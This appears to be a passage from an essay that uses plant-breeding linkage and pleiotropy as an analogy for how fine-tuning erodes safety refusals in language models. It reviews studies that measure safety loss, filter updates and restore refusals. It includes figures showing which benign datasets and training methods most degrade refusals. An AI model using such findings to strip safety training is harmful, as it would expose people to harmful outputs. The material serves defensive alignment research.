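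They attribute the remainder to the low chance of recombination so close to the gene. A crossover within 0.5 cM of the gene on a given side occurs in only about one pollen grain or egg cell in 200. The spacing of the markers probably matters too. Once the nearest marker on each side comes from the recurrent parent, the breeder cannot tell which plants have slightly shorter segments. On average, half of each gap between gene and marker should remain, which is about 1 cM in total with markers 1 cM away on both sides, and about 10 cM with markers 20 cM apart. Both figures are close to the simulated ones. Denser markers would let the breeder detect shorter segments, but finding one would require more plants.

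The simulated lengths should be read with some caution. With selection for the gene alone, the plants had 43.8 cM of donor DNA on the other chromosomes after ten backcrosses. The halving rule predicts less than 2 cM, and selection for a gene on one chromosome cannot explain the excess on the others. The large differences between the runs are better evidence than any single length.

Animal breeders face a further limit because they keep several carriers in each generation and get few offspring from each. Later selection cannot remove the stretch of donor DNA that all the remaining carriers share, which Wall et al. call "obligate drag". For a 100 cM chromosome, they estimate the length of this stretch at 200/(*Nt*) cM, where *N* is the number of carriers kept in each generation and *t* is the number of generations. With 20 carriers and seven generations, it is about 1.4 cM.

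### Looking for map distance in a network

A breeder can use these formulas before making a cross because linkage depends on where genes are, not what they do. Model weights have no comparable order. Neighbouring weights in a matrix may have unrelated functions, and averaging never swaps one stretch of a matrix for another. A useful counterpart of map distance would be something a developer could measure in advance to predict how much safety a model will lose when it gains a new skill.

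Location in the network is one candidate. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports on transplanting blocks of layers between safety-aligned models and their unaligned base models. Refusal depended mainly on layers 8 to 11, but a block's effect also depended on which other blocks came with it, and the experiments covered only two pairs of models. Guo and colleagues found that the decisive change after harmless fine-tuning was much nearer the output. Copying the aligned model's internal activity at the final layer into the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance at the start of the answer. These findings are compatible, since a model could form a refusal in its middle layers and lose it in later ones. But knowing which layers matter does not necessarily help to protect refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that freezing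 the layers identified with safety did not restore refusal in tests of fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Another possibility, proposed in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), is that safety is more likely to fail when the fine-tuning data are very similar to the data used for alignment. The paper measures similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the examples.

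However, similarity of subject matter can mislead. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares examples by their gradients, which describe how training on an example would change each weight. Examples on different subjects can have similar gradients. In models fine-tuned on insecure computer code, the gradients of the code examples could align with those of unrelated harmful behaviour that appeared afterwards. The measure of agreement reached 0.865, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other data that looked harmless but had suspicious gradients included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories.

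To test how much selecting data by its gradients protects safety, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful data. The model then gave unsafe answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. With examples chosen by another published method, the rate was still 66.7%. On a version of the model trained with about 10,000 extra safety examples, the data that method rated low-risk led to more unsafe answers than random data did (70.6% against 63.4%). Avoiding the worst examples usually reduces the loss of safety, but most of the loss remains.

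The closest thing to a map distance is the overlap score that Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They start from the Fisher information matrix, *F*, which describes how strongly small weight changes in different directions affect the probabilities of the model's responses. They estimated it for safe responses and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. If *d* is the update, written as a single column of numbers, the overlap score is

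*d*ᵀ*Fd*

This is large when the update moves the weights in sensitive directions. Suppose there are only two directions, with sensitivities of 100 and 1. An update that moves 0.3 in the sensitive direction and 0.1 in the other scores 100 × 0.3² + 1 × 0.1², or 9.01. If the two movements are the other way round, the update is the same size but scores only 1.09. (The full matrix for a language model would be far too large to compute, so Springer and colleagues treat each part of the network separately and compress the numbers by random projection.)

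They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets that ranged from school mathematics to bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier gradient method had selected as harmful to safety. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to the harm. The score also requires the update, so a developer can calculate it only after fine-tuning the model, whereas a breeder with a genetic map knows the distance between genes before the first cross.

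### Why the coupling is less predictable than linkage

The same data can do very different amounts of damage with different training methods. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless Alpaca examples in three ways. One was ASAM, which looks for weights where small further changes do little to the model's errors. The original model gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of harmful requests, and the fine-tuned versions gave these results:

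| Training method | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Using fifty times as much data improved the result slightly with full fine-tuning, but worsened it somewhat with LoRA and much more with ASAM. The learning rates and batch sizes also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of each method. It does show that a prediction based only on the original model and the data would fail.

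Springer and colleagues give a theoretical reason why coupling could grow during training. Suppose the skill's gradient at first hardly points in the safety-sensitive directions. As training changes the weights, the gradient also changes and may turn towards those directions. Early in training, this turning moves the weights along them by an amount proportional to the square of the training time. The loss of safety is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the training time. Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum loss by 16.

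The result holds only early in training and only if the gradient turns in this way. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that the aligned model is already ideal. Springer and colleagues' experiments tested the pattern of sensitivity and the overlap score, but not the fourth-power law. Guo and colleagues' results for full fine-tuning show that the damage need not keep growing between 100 and 5,000 examples.

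Researchers have not agreed on one mechanism by which fine-tuned models lose safety, which makes a general law harder to find. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists several explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a response or a small share of the weights. Or safe models may occupy a limited region of possible weight values, and fine-tuning may move a model out of it.

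For linked genes, each further backcross can only shorten the donor segment or leave it unchanged. No similar rule is known for further rounds of training a model.

### How small a part of an update can carry a skill

Breeders reduce drag by shortening the donor segment. A developer could do the equivalent by keeping only the weight changes the skill depends on and returning every other weight to its aligned value. Unlike averaging, this would leave the chosen changes at full strength.

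Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, developed a version of this called grafting. Their starting point was an ordinary pre-trained model instead of a safety-aligned one. With θ for its weights and Δθ for the update, the grafted model is

θ + γ ⊙ Δθ

Here γ contains a 1 for every weight change to keep and a 0 for every change to discard, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. The method searches for a γ that has very few ones but still gives good results on the task.

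Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Keeping the fine-tuned values of at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, preserved more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. With the larger training sets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points on single-sentence tasks and 3.4 points on two-sentence tasks. The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. Keeping the weights that had changed most worked much less well, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

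This is an even smaller proportion than the donor segment in the maize simulations, where 0.91 cM is about 0.05% of the genetic map. A short chromosome segment carries little drag because it contains few other genes, but a few thousand weights scattered through a network could still affect many kinds of behaviour.

The result also depended on the training method. The grafts worked after training with stochastic gradient descent, a basic method of adjusting weights, but not with AdamW, a more elaborate and widely used one. Penalizing the total amount of weight change made small grafts possible with AdamW too, so a skill may be confined to a few weights only if training encourages it. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) added a direct penalty on the number of weights kept. It performed about as well as the original grafting method on twelve language tasks and produced better merged models on eight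 image tasks.

For larger models, the training method again makes a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers of its own. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training, counting direct preference optimisation, a common safety-training method, as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, within a tiny tolerance, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

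Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the reinforcement-learning runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals on the reported tests and had almost identical weights. When the researchers changed only the random seed, about 60% of the weights altered in one run were also altered in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The location of these weights is therefore partly repeatable, a little like a gene's fixed place on a chromosome, but they are spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every matrix.

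In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, while adjusting only 13 parameters. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with the same 13 parameters raised it only to 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

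TinyLoRA can alter weights throughout the network by training only 13 numbers. It starts from the main directions of each existing weight matrix and combines them in fixed random patterns. The trained numbers set the strength of each pattern, and many matrices share the same numbers. In breeding terms, a short set of instructions can affect a large region.

The model may also have had most of the skill before training. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already knew the mathematics and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Their paper also reports a second GSM8K baseline for the original model, taken from earlier work, of 88.2% instead of 76%. Against that baseline, the gain from training 13 numbers looks much smaller. The Llama models they tested needed about ten times as many trained numbers as the Qwen models to reach the same performance, and the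 experiments covered only mathematics.

Safety can also fit into a small update. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports a method that finds safety-related directions in a model's internal activity and trains only within them. Updating 0.24% of the weights of Gemma-2-2B gave a safety rate of 96.8%, compared with 94.6% for a model that had gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and 87.6% for ordinary LoRA. These results don't show whether the updated weights are separate from those that carry a new skill.

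The skill studies also do not show whether a smaller update for the same skill causes a smaller loss of refusals. Panigrahi and colleagues measured accuracy and certainty on language tasks, *Localize-and-Stitch* compared language and image tasks, Mukherjee and colleagues reported tests of reasoning, science and mathematics, and Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

In theory, it may not remove the loss completely. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues that no set of weights can contain a skill without also affecting general features, because individual weights contribute to several features at once. This resembles pleiotropy more than linkage. The argument gives no estimate of the effect on refusals, but a developer could measure it by grafting a skill onto an aligned model, one small set of weight changes at a time,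 and recording the safety rate and task accuracy.

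## Can the safety loss be separated from the new skill?

When an unwanted trait keeps appearing with a wanted one, breeders need to know whether the cause is linkage (two neighbouring genes) or pleiotropy (one gene with both effects). Growing a few thousand more plants in the hope of separating the traits is worthwhile only if the cause is linkage.

To tell linkage from pleiotropy, breeders look for recombinants, plants in which a crossover has occurred between the two supposed genes. If one of these plants has the wanted trait without the unwanted one, the traits have separate genes. Finding no recombinants is weaker evidence, because very tight linkage can look like pleiotropy. Two genes 0.1 cM apart separate in about one pollen grain or egg cell in 1,000, so the chance of at least one recombinant among 3,000 plants is 1 − 0.999^3000, or 95%. At 0.01 cM, the chance is 26%. Breeders who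 find no recombinants therefore have to test the gene itself, for example by disabling it and checking whether both traits change.

The counterpart of a recombinant is a model that has the new skill and still refuses harmful requests as the aligned model does. One such model is enough to show that the skill and the refusals can coexist. The developer also needs to know how to make one, because keeping only some changes from the existing update is a different repair from retraining the model.

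### Drought and height in rice

Starting in the 1960s, breeders replaced tall traditional rice with short varieties that stay upright when farmers apply fertilizer. These varieties are short because their copy of the gene *sd1* lacks 383 DNA letters and no longer works. They yield well under irrigation but often do badly in drought. A region of chromosome 1 called *qDTY1.1*, which raises yields in dry conditions, is so close to *sd1* that researchers long debated whether *sd1* itself was responsible for the effect, according to *Linkages and Interactions Analysis of Major Effect Drought Grain Yield QTLs*.

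In *Drought susceptibility of modern rice varieties*, Vikram, Swamy and colleagues (2015) crossed N22, a tall drought-tolerant rice, with the short variety Swarna and backcrossed the offspring to Swarna to look for recombinants. From 3,000 BC3 plants, they picked 217 that were about as short as Swarna and tested them for markers in the drought region. Only two combined N22's drought region with the short-stem version of *sd1*.

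Vikram and colleagues bred 160 lines, with crossovers at different points, from the descendants of just two plants. All the lines had the short-stem version of *sd1*, and their heights and flowering times were too similar to explain a large difference in yield. In drought, lines with N22's DNA just beyond *sd1* yielded over 1,000 kilograms per hectare more than lines with Swarna's DNA there, so the drought gene was separate from the height gene. Three of the short lines clearly outyielded Swarna in a severe drought trial, and the breeders found no loss of yield under good conditions. *Genotyping-by-sequencing based QTL mapping for rice grain yield* later narrowed the drought region from 3.95 million DNA letters to 1.2 million, a stretch that excludes the DNA associated with tallness.

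Vikram and colleagues also found recombinants at three other genomic regions linked to drought tolerance, where the apparent drawbacks of tolerance were tall stems, lower yields under irrigation and very early flowering.

In existing rice varieties, short stems almost always come with drought sensitivity. Among about 3,000 sequenced kinds of rice, 99.9% of those with a short-stem version of *sd1* lacked N22's version of the drought region. This pattern arose from which plants breeders kept, and the new lines show that rice can be both short and drought-tolerant. A strong correlation is therefore poor evidence of pleiotropy, in plants or in models.

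### Mildew resistance in barley and wheat

Powdery mildew is a fungal disease of cereals. Barley plants with a working *Mlo* gene are susceptible to it, but *mlo* mutants, in which the gene no longer works, resist almost every strain. Acevedo‐Garcia, Spencer and colleagues (2016), in *mlo‐based powdery mildew resistance in hexaploid bread wheat*, note that both natural and artificially induced mutations give this resistance, and that it typically has side effects. These include deposits in the leaves and signs of early ageing.

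Linkage cannot easily explain this pattern. If a neighbouring gene caused the side effects, a new mutation in *Mlo* would give resistance without them. Disabling *Mlo* itself produces both the resistance and the side effects, so recombination cannot separate them.

Breeders can still choose a weaker mutation. *Evidence for Allele-Specific Levels of Enhanced Susceptibility of Wheat mlo Mutants* compares several in wheat, which has three copies of the gene. Disabling all three gave full resistance to mildew, while mutations that only altered the protein gave partial resistance. But the fungus that causes another disease, wheat blast, grew further into the tissue of plants with stronger mildew resistance, so choosing among these mutations means trading resistance to one disease for resistance to the other. A developer who scales an update up or down faces a similar tradeoff whenever skill and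 harm rise together.

The side effects also depend on the species and the plant's age. Young wheat mutants did not have the leaf deposits or early ageing seen in barley mutants, but according to Xinhua (2022), the effects of disrupting the gene in wheat include small plants, early ageing and lower yields.

A second genetic effect removed the growth penalty. *Genome-edited powdery mildew resistance in wheat without growth penalties* (2022) describes a wheat mutant called Tamlo-R32, which lacks 304,000 DNA letters at one of the three *Mlo* copies. The deletion changed how the surrounding DNA is packed, which switched on a nearby gene, *TaTMT3B*, that makes a sugar-transporting protein. The plants resisted mildew and still grew and yielded normally. The researchers traced the restored growth and yields to the activated sugar gene and used genome editing to put the same deletion into elite varieties.

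*Mlo* still had both of its effects in these plants, but another gene compensated for one of them. Pleiotropy rules out repair by recombination, but not repair by adding something new.

### Filtering the harm out of an update

Several methods for repairing fine-tuned models assume that safety depends on particular directions of weight change. If so, a developer could find those directions and remove the harmful part of the fine-tuning update. Suppose an update moves the weights by 0.3 in a safety direction and by 0.4 in another direction at right angles to it. Projecting the update away from the safety direction removes the 0.3 and keeps the 0.4. This would be a perfect repair if the first movement caused only harm and the second only added skill.

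Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights (from before alignment) from the aligned model's. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way to rank the directions in a matrix by how much of it they account for, and took the top *k* as candidate safety directions. If *U* is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the two projections of the update Δθ are

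*UU*ᵀΔθ, which keeps the part along the candidate directions, and

Δθ − *UU*ᵀΔθ, which removes it.

They added the result back to the aligned model's weights and tested the new model.

Any filter that discards part of an update will probably reduce both its good and bad effects, so Ponkshe and colleagues also tested arbitrary filters. In one control, they picked directions at random from the same decomposition instead of taking the top ones. In another, they took directions from a matrix of random numbers. They also repeated the tests with candidate directions from models they had trained only to give safe answers, in case ordinary alignment mixes safety with too much else.

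The first test used two sets of single-purpose updates, one from fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics problems and the other from fine-tuning on 4,000 harmful answers. If the candidate directions were specific to safety, they should have contained a larger share of the harmful updates than of the mathematical ones. They contained about the same share of both, and no more than random directions did.

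The candidate directions had stronger effects than random ones on both useful and harmful behaviour. With a quarter of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 21% on mathematics word problems, compared with 17% for directions from the random matrix. After harmful training, its average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.29 with the candidate directions and 3.05 with random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any training along the candidate directions changes behaviour strongly.

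The next test was closer to a real repair. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics problems, then removed the candidate safety directions from the update. As they removed more, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the candidate directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, but did not reduce harmfulness any faster.

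The scores below come from the same mixed training, with half of the directions kept. (Ponkshe and colleagues discuss these figures as evidence about removal, but label them as results of the other projection. The label fits better, because the scores approach the fine-tuned model's as the number of directions rises. The random directions come from the random matrix.)

| Model | Accuracy: aligned | Candidate half | Random half | Fine-tuned | Harm score: aligned | Candidate half | Random half | Fine-tuned |
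|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 25% | 22% | 37% | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.96 |

Ponkshe and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as proportional to the gain in safety, which is only roughly true. Llama-2 kept half of its gain in accuracy with less than a third of the increase in harm, while Qwen2.5-7B kept a seventh of its gain with nearly half of the increase in harm. But Llama-2 did just as well with random directions, so knowing the candidate safety directions didn't help. Some simple merges succeed because skill and refusals can change at different rates as an update shrinks, and this probably explains Llama-2's better balance too.

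The results were similar when they filtered one layer at a time and when they used direct preference optimisation for the safety training. In the two Qwen models they checked, general knowledge scores stayed level and refusals of harmless requests stayed between 3% and 6%, so the fall in harm was not a side effect of damage to the model.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the safety directions might lie elsewhere by measuring how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. Alignment training and harmful training have opposite effects on safety, so if both acted on a common set of safety directions, their updates should overlap strongly. But their overlap was never the largest, and harmful training overlapped more with mathematics training.

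They found a similar overlap between harmful and harmless prompts in the models' internal activity. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that harmful requests can still be identified from this activity. Both findings can be true, because two groups of prompts may vary along the same main directions and still differ consistently along a minor one. Ponkshe and colleagues also accept that adjusting internal activity in a single direction can turn refusals on or off in a particular model, but they deny that such a direction is specific to safety and stays the same as training continues.

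Projection based on the difference between an aligned model and its base is unlikely to remove harm without a comparable loss of skill. The experiments do not rule out other repairs. They tested only linear filters, which keep or remove a whole direction across a weight matrix, and did not try selecting individual weights, as in grafting, or training the model further. The harm also came from examples that taught it directly, and the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning could have a different structure.

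In breeding terms, Ponkshe and colleagues tried one way of producing recombinants, models that keep the new skill without the safety loss, and found none. This makes pleiotropy, where the same changes cause both, more likely but doesn't prove it.

### Refusals that return when the skill is removed

If fine-tuning had erased the safety training, removing the skill would not bring refusals back. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained both models, R1-8B (based on Llama) and R1-7B (based on Qwen), on long worked solutions. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, R1-8B gave harmful responses 33% of the time and R1-7B did so 45% of the time.

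Extra instructions recovered some safety without changing any weights. The most effective of three published prompting methods reduced the rates to 17% and 23%, but it also reduced accuracy on mathematics word problems by 11 percentage points in both models. Li and colleagues suspected that the safe behaviour was still present but suppressed by the reasoning skill.

They then removed the parts of each model that seemed specific to reasoning. They rated each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the strength of the inputs it receives, once using reasoning examples and once using safety examples. They deleted the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. They call these "neurons", although the formula rates individual weights. Safety improved markedly in both models, while deleting a random 20% of the neurons made no difference.

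The random control makes it unlikely that general damage explains the result, although it may not have removed the same amount, since the procedure for the reasoning weights could delete from 10% to 40% of the total. The tests were also not fully independent of the method, because Li and colleagues used material from AdvBench both to choose which weights to protect and to measure safety. They also chose the 40% and 30% thresholds based on results from JailbreakBench. The size of the recovery may therefore be somewhat overstated, but safe behaviour returned after deletions alone, which is good evidence that much of it had been inactive rather than erased.

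Deleting the weights behind a skill is no use to someone who wants to keep the skill. To get both, Li and colleagues had to train the model again. They added LoRA adapters and trained them for 300 steps towards two targets. On harmful requests, the model's internal activity should resemble that of the pruned model, which also received a reminder not to produce harmful content. On examples of the skill, the activity should stay as it was before pruning. These are the results for four reasoning models and a medical one, with harmful responses on JailbreakBench:

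| Model | Harmful responses before | After | Task accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| R1-7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| R1-14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | 66% | 6% | 77% | 74% |

(Task accuracy is for mathematics word problems in the first four models and medical examination questions in the last.)

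A financial model improved from 47% to 3%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 2–3% to 3–4%, in the models Li and colleagues checked, so the new models were not simply refusing everything.

These models have nearly all of the skill and almost none of the harm, so the skill and safety can coexist in the same weights. But new training produced this combination, which makes it more like the wheat with the activated sugar gene than the short, drought-tolerant rice. Li and colleagues did not show that selecting from the original update would have failed.

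The R1 models also differ from a backcrossed line because, as Li and colleagues describe them, they have no safety-aligned predecessor that a developer could merge them back to. OpenThinker-7B is closer to backcrossing because it was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an aligned chat model, and it improved just as much as the others.

### A trade-off that training could not escape

Training for both goals does not always work so well. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Safety meant avoiding harmful actions, and most of the requests were legitimate. In one task, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but afterwards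 it asked the user for the dose.

Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. A separate model scores each attempt for safety and for helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. The guess scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, and the question scored 3 and 2. Plaut then trained four open models with direct preference optimisation on pairs of recorded attempts. Some runs trained for safety alone, some for helpfulness alone, some for one and then the other, and some for both together.

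Across all the runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation in how the two scores changed (R² = 0.77). The models trained for both safety and helpfulness also fell on this line, at a different point.

The tasks do not require a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. An agent that uses its tools to find the safe course and then acts can score 3 on both. Before any of Plaut's training, GPT-5 mini came closer to this than Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 2.52 for helpfulness and 2.44 for safety, compared with 2.17 and 1.47. In the recorded attempts that supplied the training pairs, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). The trade-off appeared when Plaut trained models on those attempts.

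This resembles the link between short stems and drought sensitivity, which was nearly universal until breeders produced exceptions. Plaut leaves the cause open. Direct preference optimisation may be poor at finding such strategies, or safety and helpfulness may interact in a deeper way in these models. The joint goal also had far fewer usable training pairs than either goal alone, which may be enough to explain the disappointing results of the joint runs. The experiments covered one benchmark, one kind of training and models of 7 to 14 billion weights.

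Plaut also found that later training did not easily undo safety. To measure this, Plaut compared models trained for safety and then helpfulness with models trained for only one of them:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the benefit of the safety training, and 0 means that it removed all of it. The average was 0.84. When safety training came second, only about 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in chat models, where a little further training can remove most refusals. Plaut cautions that the helpfulness training may simply have been weak. The result at least shows that how closely skill and safety are linked depends on what the safe behaviour is. An agent that has learned to check before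 acting may keep doing so because checking also helps it finish the task.

### When the skill requires the refused answer

In all the cases so far, one model could in principle satisfy both demands, but that is not always possible. Suppose a security company fine-tunes a model to write working attack code for testing its clients' systems. The aligned model refuses those requests, while the new skill is answering them, and a model can't do both when the prompts are identical.

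A simple calculation gives the limit. Suppose two sets of instructions demand different answers to a share *c* of all prompts and the same answer to the rest. A model can satisfy at most one of them on each disputed prompt, so its average accuracy under the two can be no higher than

1 − *c*/2

The best possible average is 90% when a fifth of the prompts are in dispute and 50% when all of them are. No choice of weights or training method can raise this limit.

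Gilestro tested how such conflicts affect merging, in experiments unrelated to safety. Each experiment used a pair of small image classifiers that started from the same trained network. Gilestro trained both on the same images, but gave some classes different labels for each network, and then averaged their weights. As the share of classes with conflicting labels increased, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

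That is much lower than the conflict alone requires, since keeping either network unchanged would have satisfied one set of labels. Averaging two contradictory answers can produce one that is wrong under both. Renumbering the networks' internal units to match before averaging repairs many failed merges, but here it only reduced the extra error from 0.502 to 0.497. When two networks had learned the same labels from different random starts, the extra error was much smaller, and renumbering removed almost all of it.

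Long separate training did no such damage when there was no conflict. Gilestro trained pairs of classifiers on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as the original network had been trained. Each forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 overall, but averaging the two classifiers produced one that scored 0.955, however long they had trained.

Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite ways to answer requests such as "sort this list", which didn't specify a direction. When all of the specialists' training on these requests conflicted, the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on them, while the specialists scored 0.23 to 0.25. Specialists in different tasks merged better after longer training. Accuracy on their separate tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95 as training increased from one pass through the data to twelve. Gilestro acknowledges that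 other studies have found longer training harmful.

A merge can go wrong even when the skills don't conflict. In the six-generation experiment, Gilestro moved two skills with incompatible answer formats to the beginning or the end of the sequence. Models that had to merge in every generation collapsed with both orderings, and in one case the collapse began before the conflicting skills were added.

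Gilestro also looked for a warning sign that a developer could check before merging. In 39 pairs of specialist language models, the more often the two parents gave different answers to the same test questions, the more accuracy the merge lost (a rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between the parents' weights did not predict the loss. The angle between their updates did not reliably predict it either, as its correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs with shared prompts and no conflict. The angle had looked like the best predictor only because the conflicting pairs had also trained on the same prompts.

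A developer restoring safety could use the same check, but would also have to ask which harmful requests the new skill requires the model to answer. Disagreement between the aligned and fine-tuned models on harmful requests is not enough to show a contradiction, because the fine-tuned model may be answering requests that its new job never required it to answer. For harmless fine-tuning, the skill should require almost none of these answers. The Alpaca examples that removed most of Llama-3.1's refusals did not require it to answer harmful requests, but they did show it answering one request after another, and it may have extended that habit to requests it used to refuse. New training can correct such a habit, but if there is a real contradiction, the developer has to decide what the model should do.

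### Telling the cases apart

Selecting weights can separate the skill from the safety loss if some part of the existing update gives the model the skill without damaging its refusals. Adding that part to the aligned model would produce a model that passes both the task test and the safety test. Finding it is like finding the two rice plants that were short and carried the drought region. Some models don't need this selection. Farn and colleagues removed most of the harm from LLaMA-3's medical version by multiplying the whole update by a single number, λ. But a model with *n* weights has 2^*n* possible selections, too many for a developer to try, so when one method such as projection fails, most selections remain untested.

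In some models, new training may be the only way to separate the safety loss from the skill. No selection from Δθ would work for these models, but another set of weights would have both the skill and the refusals. Because nobody can rule out every selection, "only" will usually mean that the selection methods tried so far have failed. Li and colleagues showed that new training can succeed, and Plaut showed that it can also fail to find a good combination that exists. Further training on a few safety examples is another repair of this kind.

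When the two demands contradict each other, no weights can satisfy both on the same prompt. The developer can decide which demand takes priority, or change the prompts so that the two demands no longer apply to the same one. For example, the security company might train its model to write attack code when the prompt includes proof that the client has authorised the test, and to refuse when it doesn't.

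A single fine-tuned model can contain more than one of these problems. Suppose a hospital trains a model to answer doctors' questions about poisons, and the model afterwards also helps with fraud. The help with fraud has nothing to do with the skill, so selecting weights or training again might remove it. But the hospital needs the model to answer questions about lethal doses, which the aligned model may have learned to refuse. A repair that restored every original refusal would remove part of the new skill.

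## Using markers to choose what to restore

A developer cannot try every part of a fine-tuning update, so selective repair needs a quick way to decide which weights to move back towards their aligned values. Plant breeders use DNA markers to choose among thousands of seedlings. Several repair methods for language models similarly score each layer or group of weights to guide this choice.

### What breeders do with markers

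Breeders use markers to find the plants that carry the gene they want. Testing a seedling's leaf for the marker is quicker than growing the plant and exposing it to disease, and it also detects single copies of recessive genes. The test works because the marker and the gene lie on the same piece of DNA and are usually inherited together.

The link between a marker and a gene weakens with each generation. If the marker is 5 cM from the gene, recombination separates them in about 5% of pollen grains or egg cells. If breeders test only for that marker, the chance that a selected plant still has the gene after six backcrosses is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Testing a marker on each side is much safer, because a plant with both markers can lose the gene only if crossovers occur on both sides in the same generation. With markers 5 cM away on each side, the chance rises to about 98%. The best marker is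 the useful mutation itself, because recombination cannot separate it from the gene. For example, breeders can test for the 383 DNA letters missing from the short-stem version of *sd1*.

Breeders can also use markers close to the gene to pick plants in which a crossover has shortened the donor segment. This selection removed most of the linkage drag in maize simulations by Peng and colleagues.

On the rest of the genome, markers help breeders find the plants with the most DNA from the recurrent parent. BC1 plants average 75%, but a breeder who finds one with 85% is already close to the BC2 average of 87.5% and has saved most of a generation. In 1996, Visscher and colleagues estimated from simulations with markers 10 to 20 cM apart that markers save one to two backcross generations.

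A marker is a poor guide when the breeder is unsure where the gene is. For traits such as yield, breeders estimate a gene's position by comparing the markers and performance of many plants, and the estimate can be wrong by 10 cM or more. Suppose the estimate is off by 12 cM and the breeder tests markers 5 cM on either side of it. The gene is then 7 cM beyond the nearer marker, and after six backcrosses only about 65% of the plants that pass the test still have the gene. Visscher and colleagues therefore advised breeders to keep a segment of about 10 to 20 cM around the estimated position, even for genes they had mapped fairly precisely, although keeping a longer segment increases linkage drag.

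Breeders also have to check a marker in each new cross. A marker is useless if both parents have the same version, and the version that accompanies resistance in one donor may accompany susceptibility in another. If the marker passes this check, its distance from the gene determines how often it will predict resistance incorrectly.

### From ancestry to function

A breeder can select offspring mainly by ancestry, because the breeder wants the recurrent parent's DNA everywhere except at the target gene. A developer who has the models from before and after fine-tuning knows every change that fine-tuning made, but also needs to know what each change does. The scores in the following methods are attempts to estimate those effects from the weights or from the model's responses to a small set of examples.

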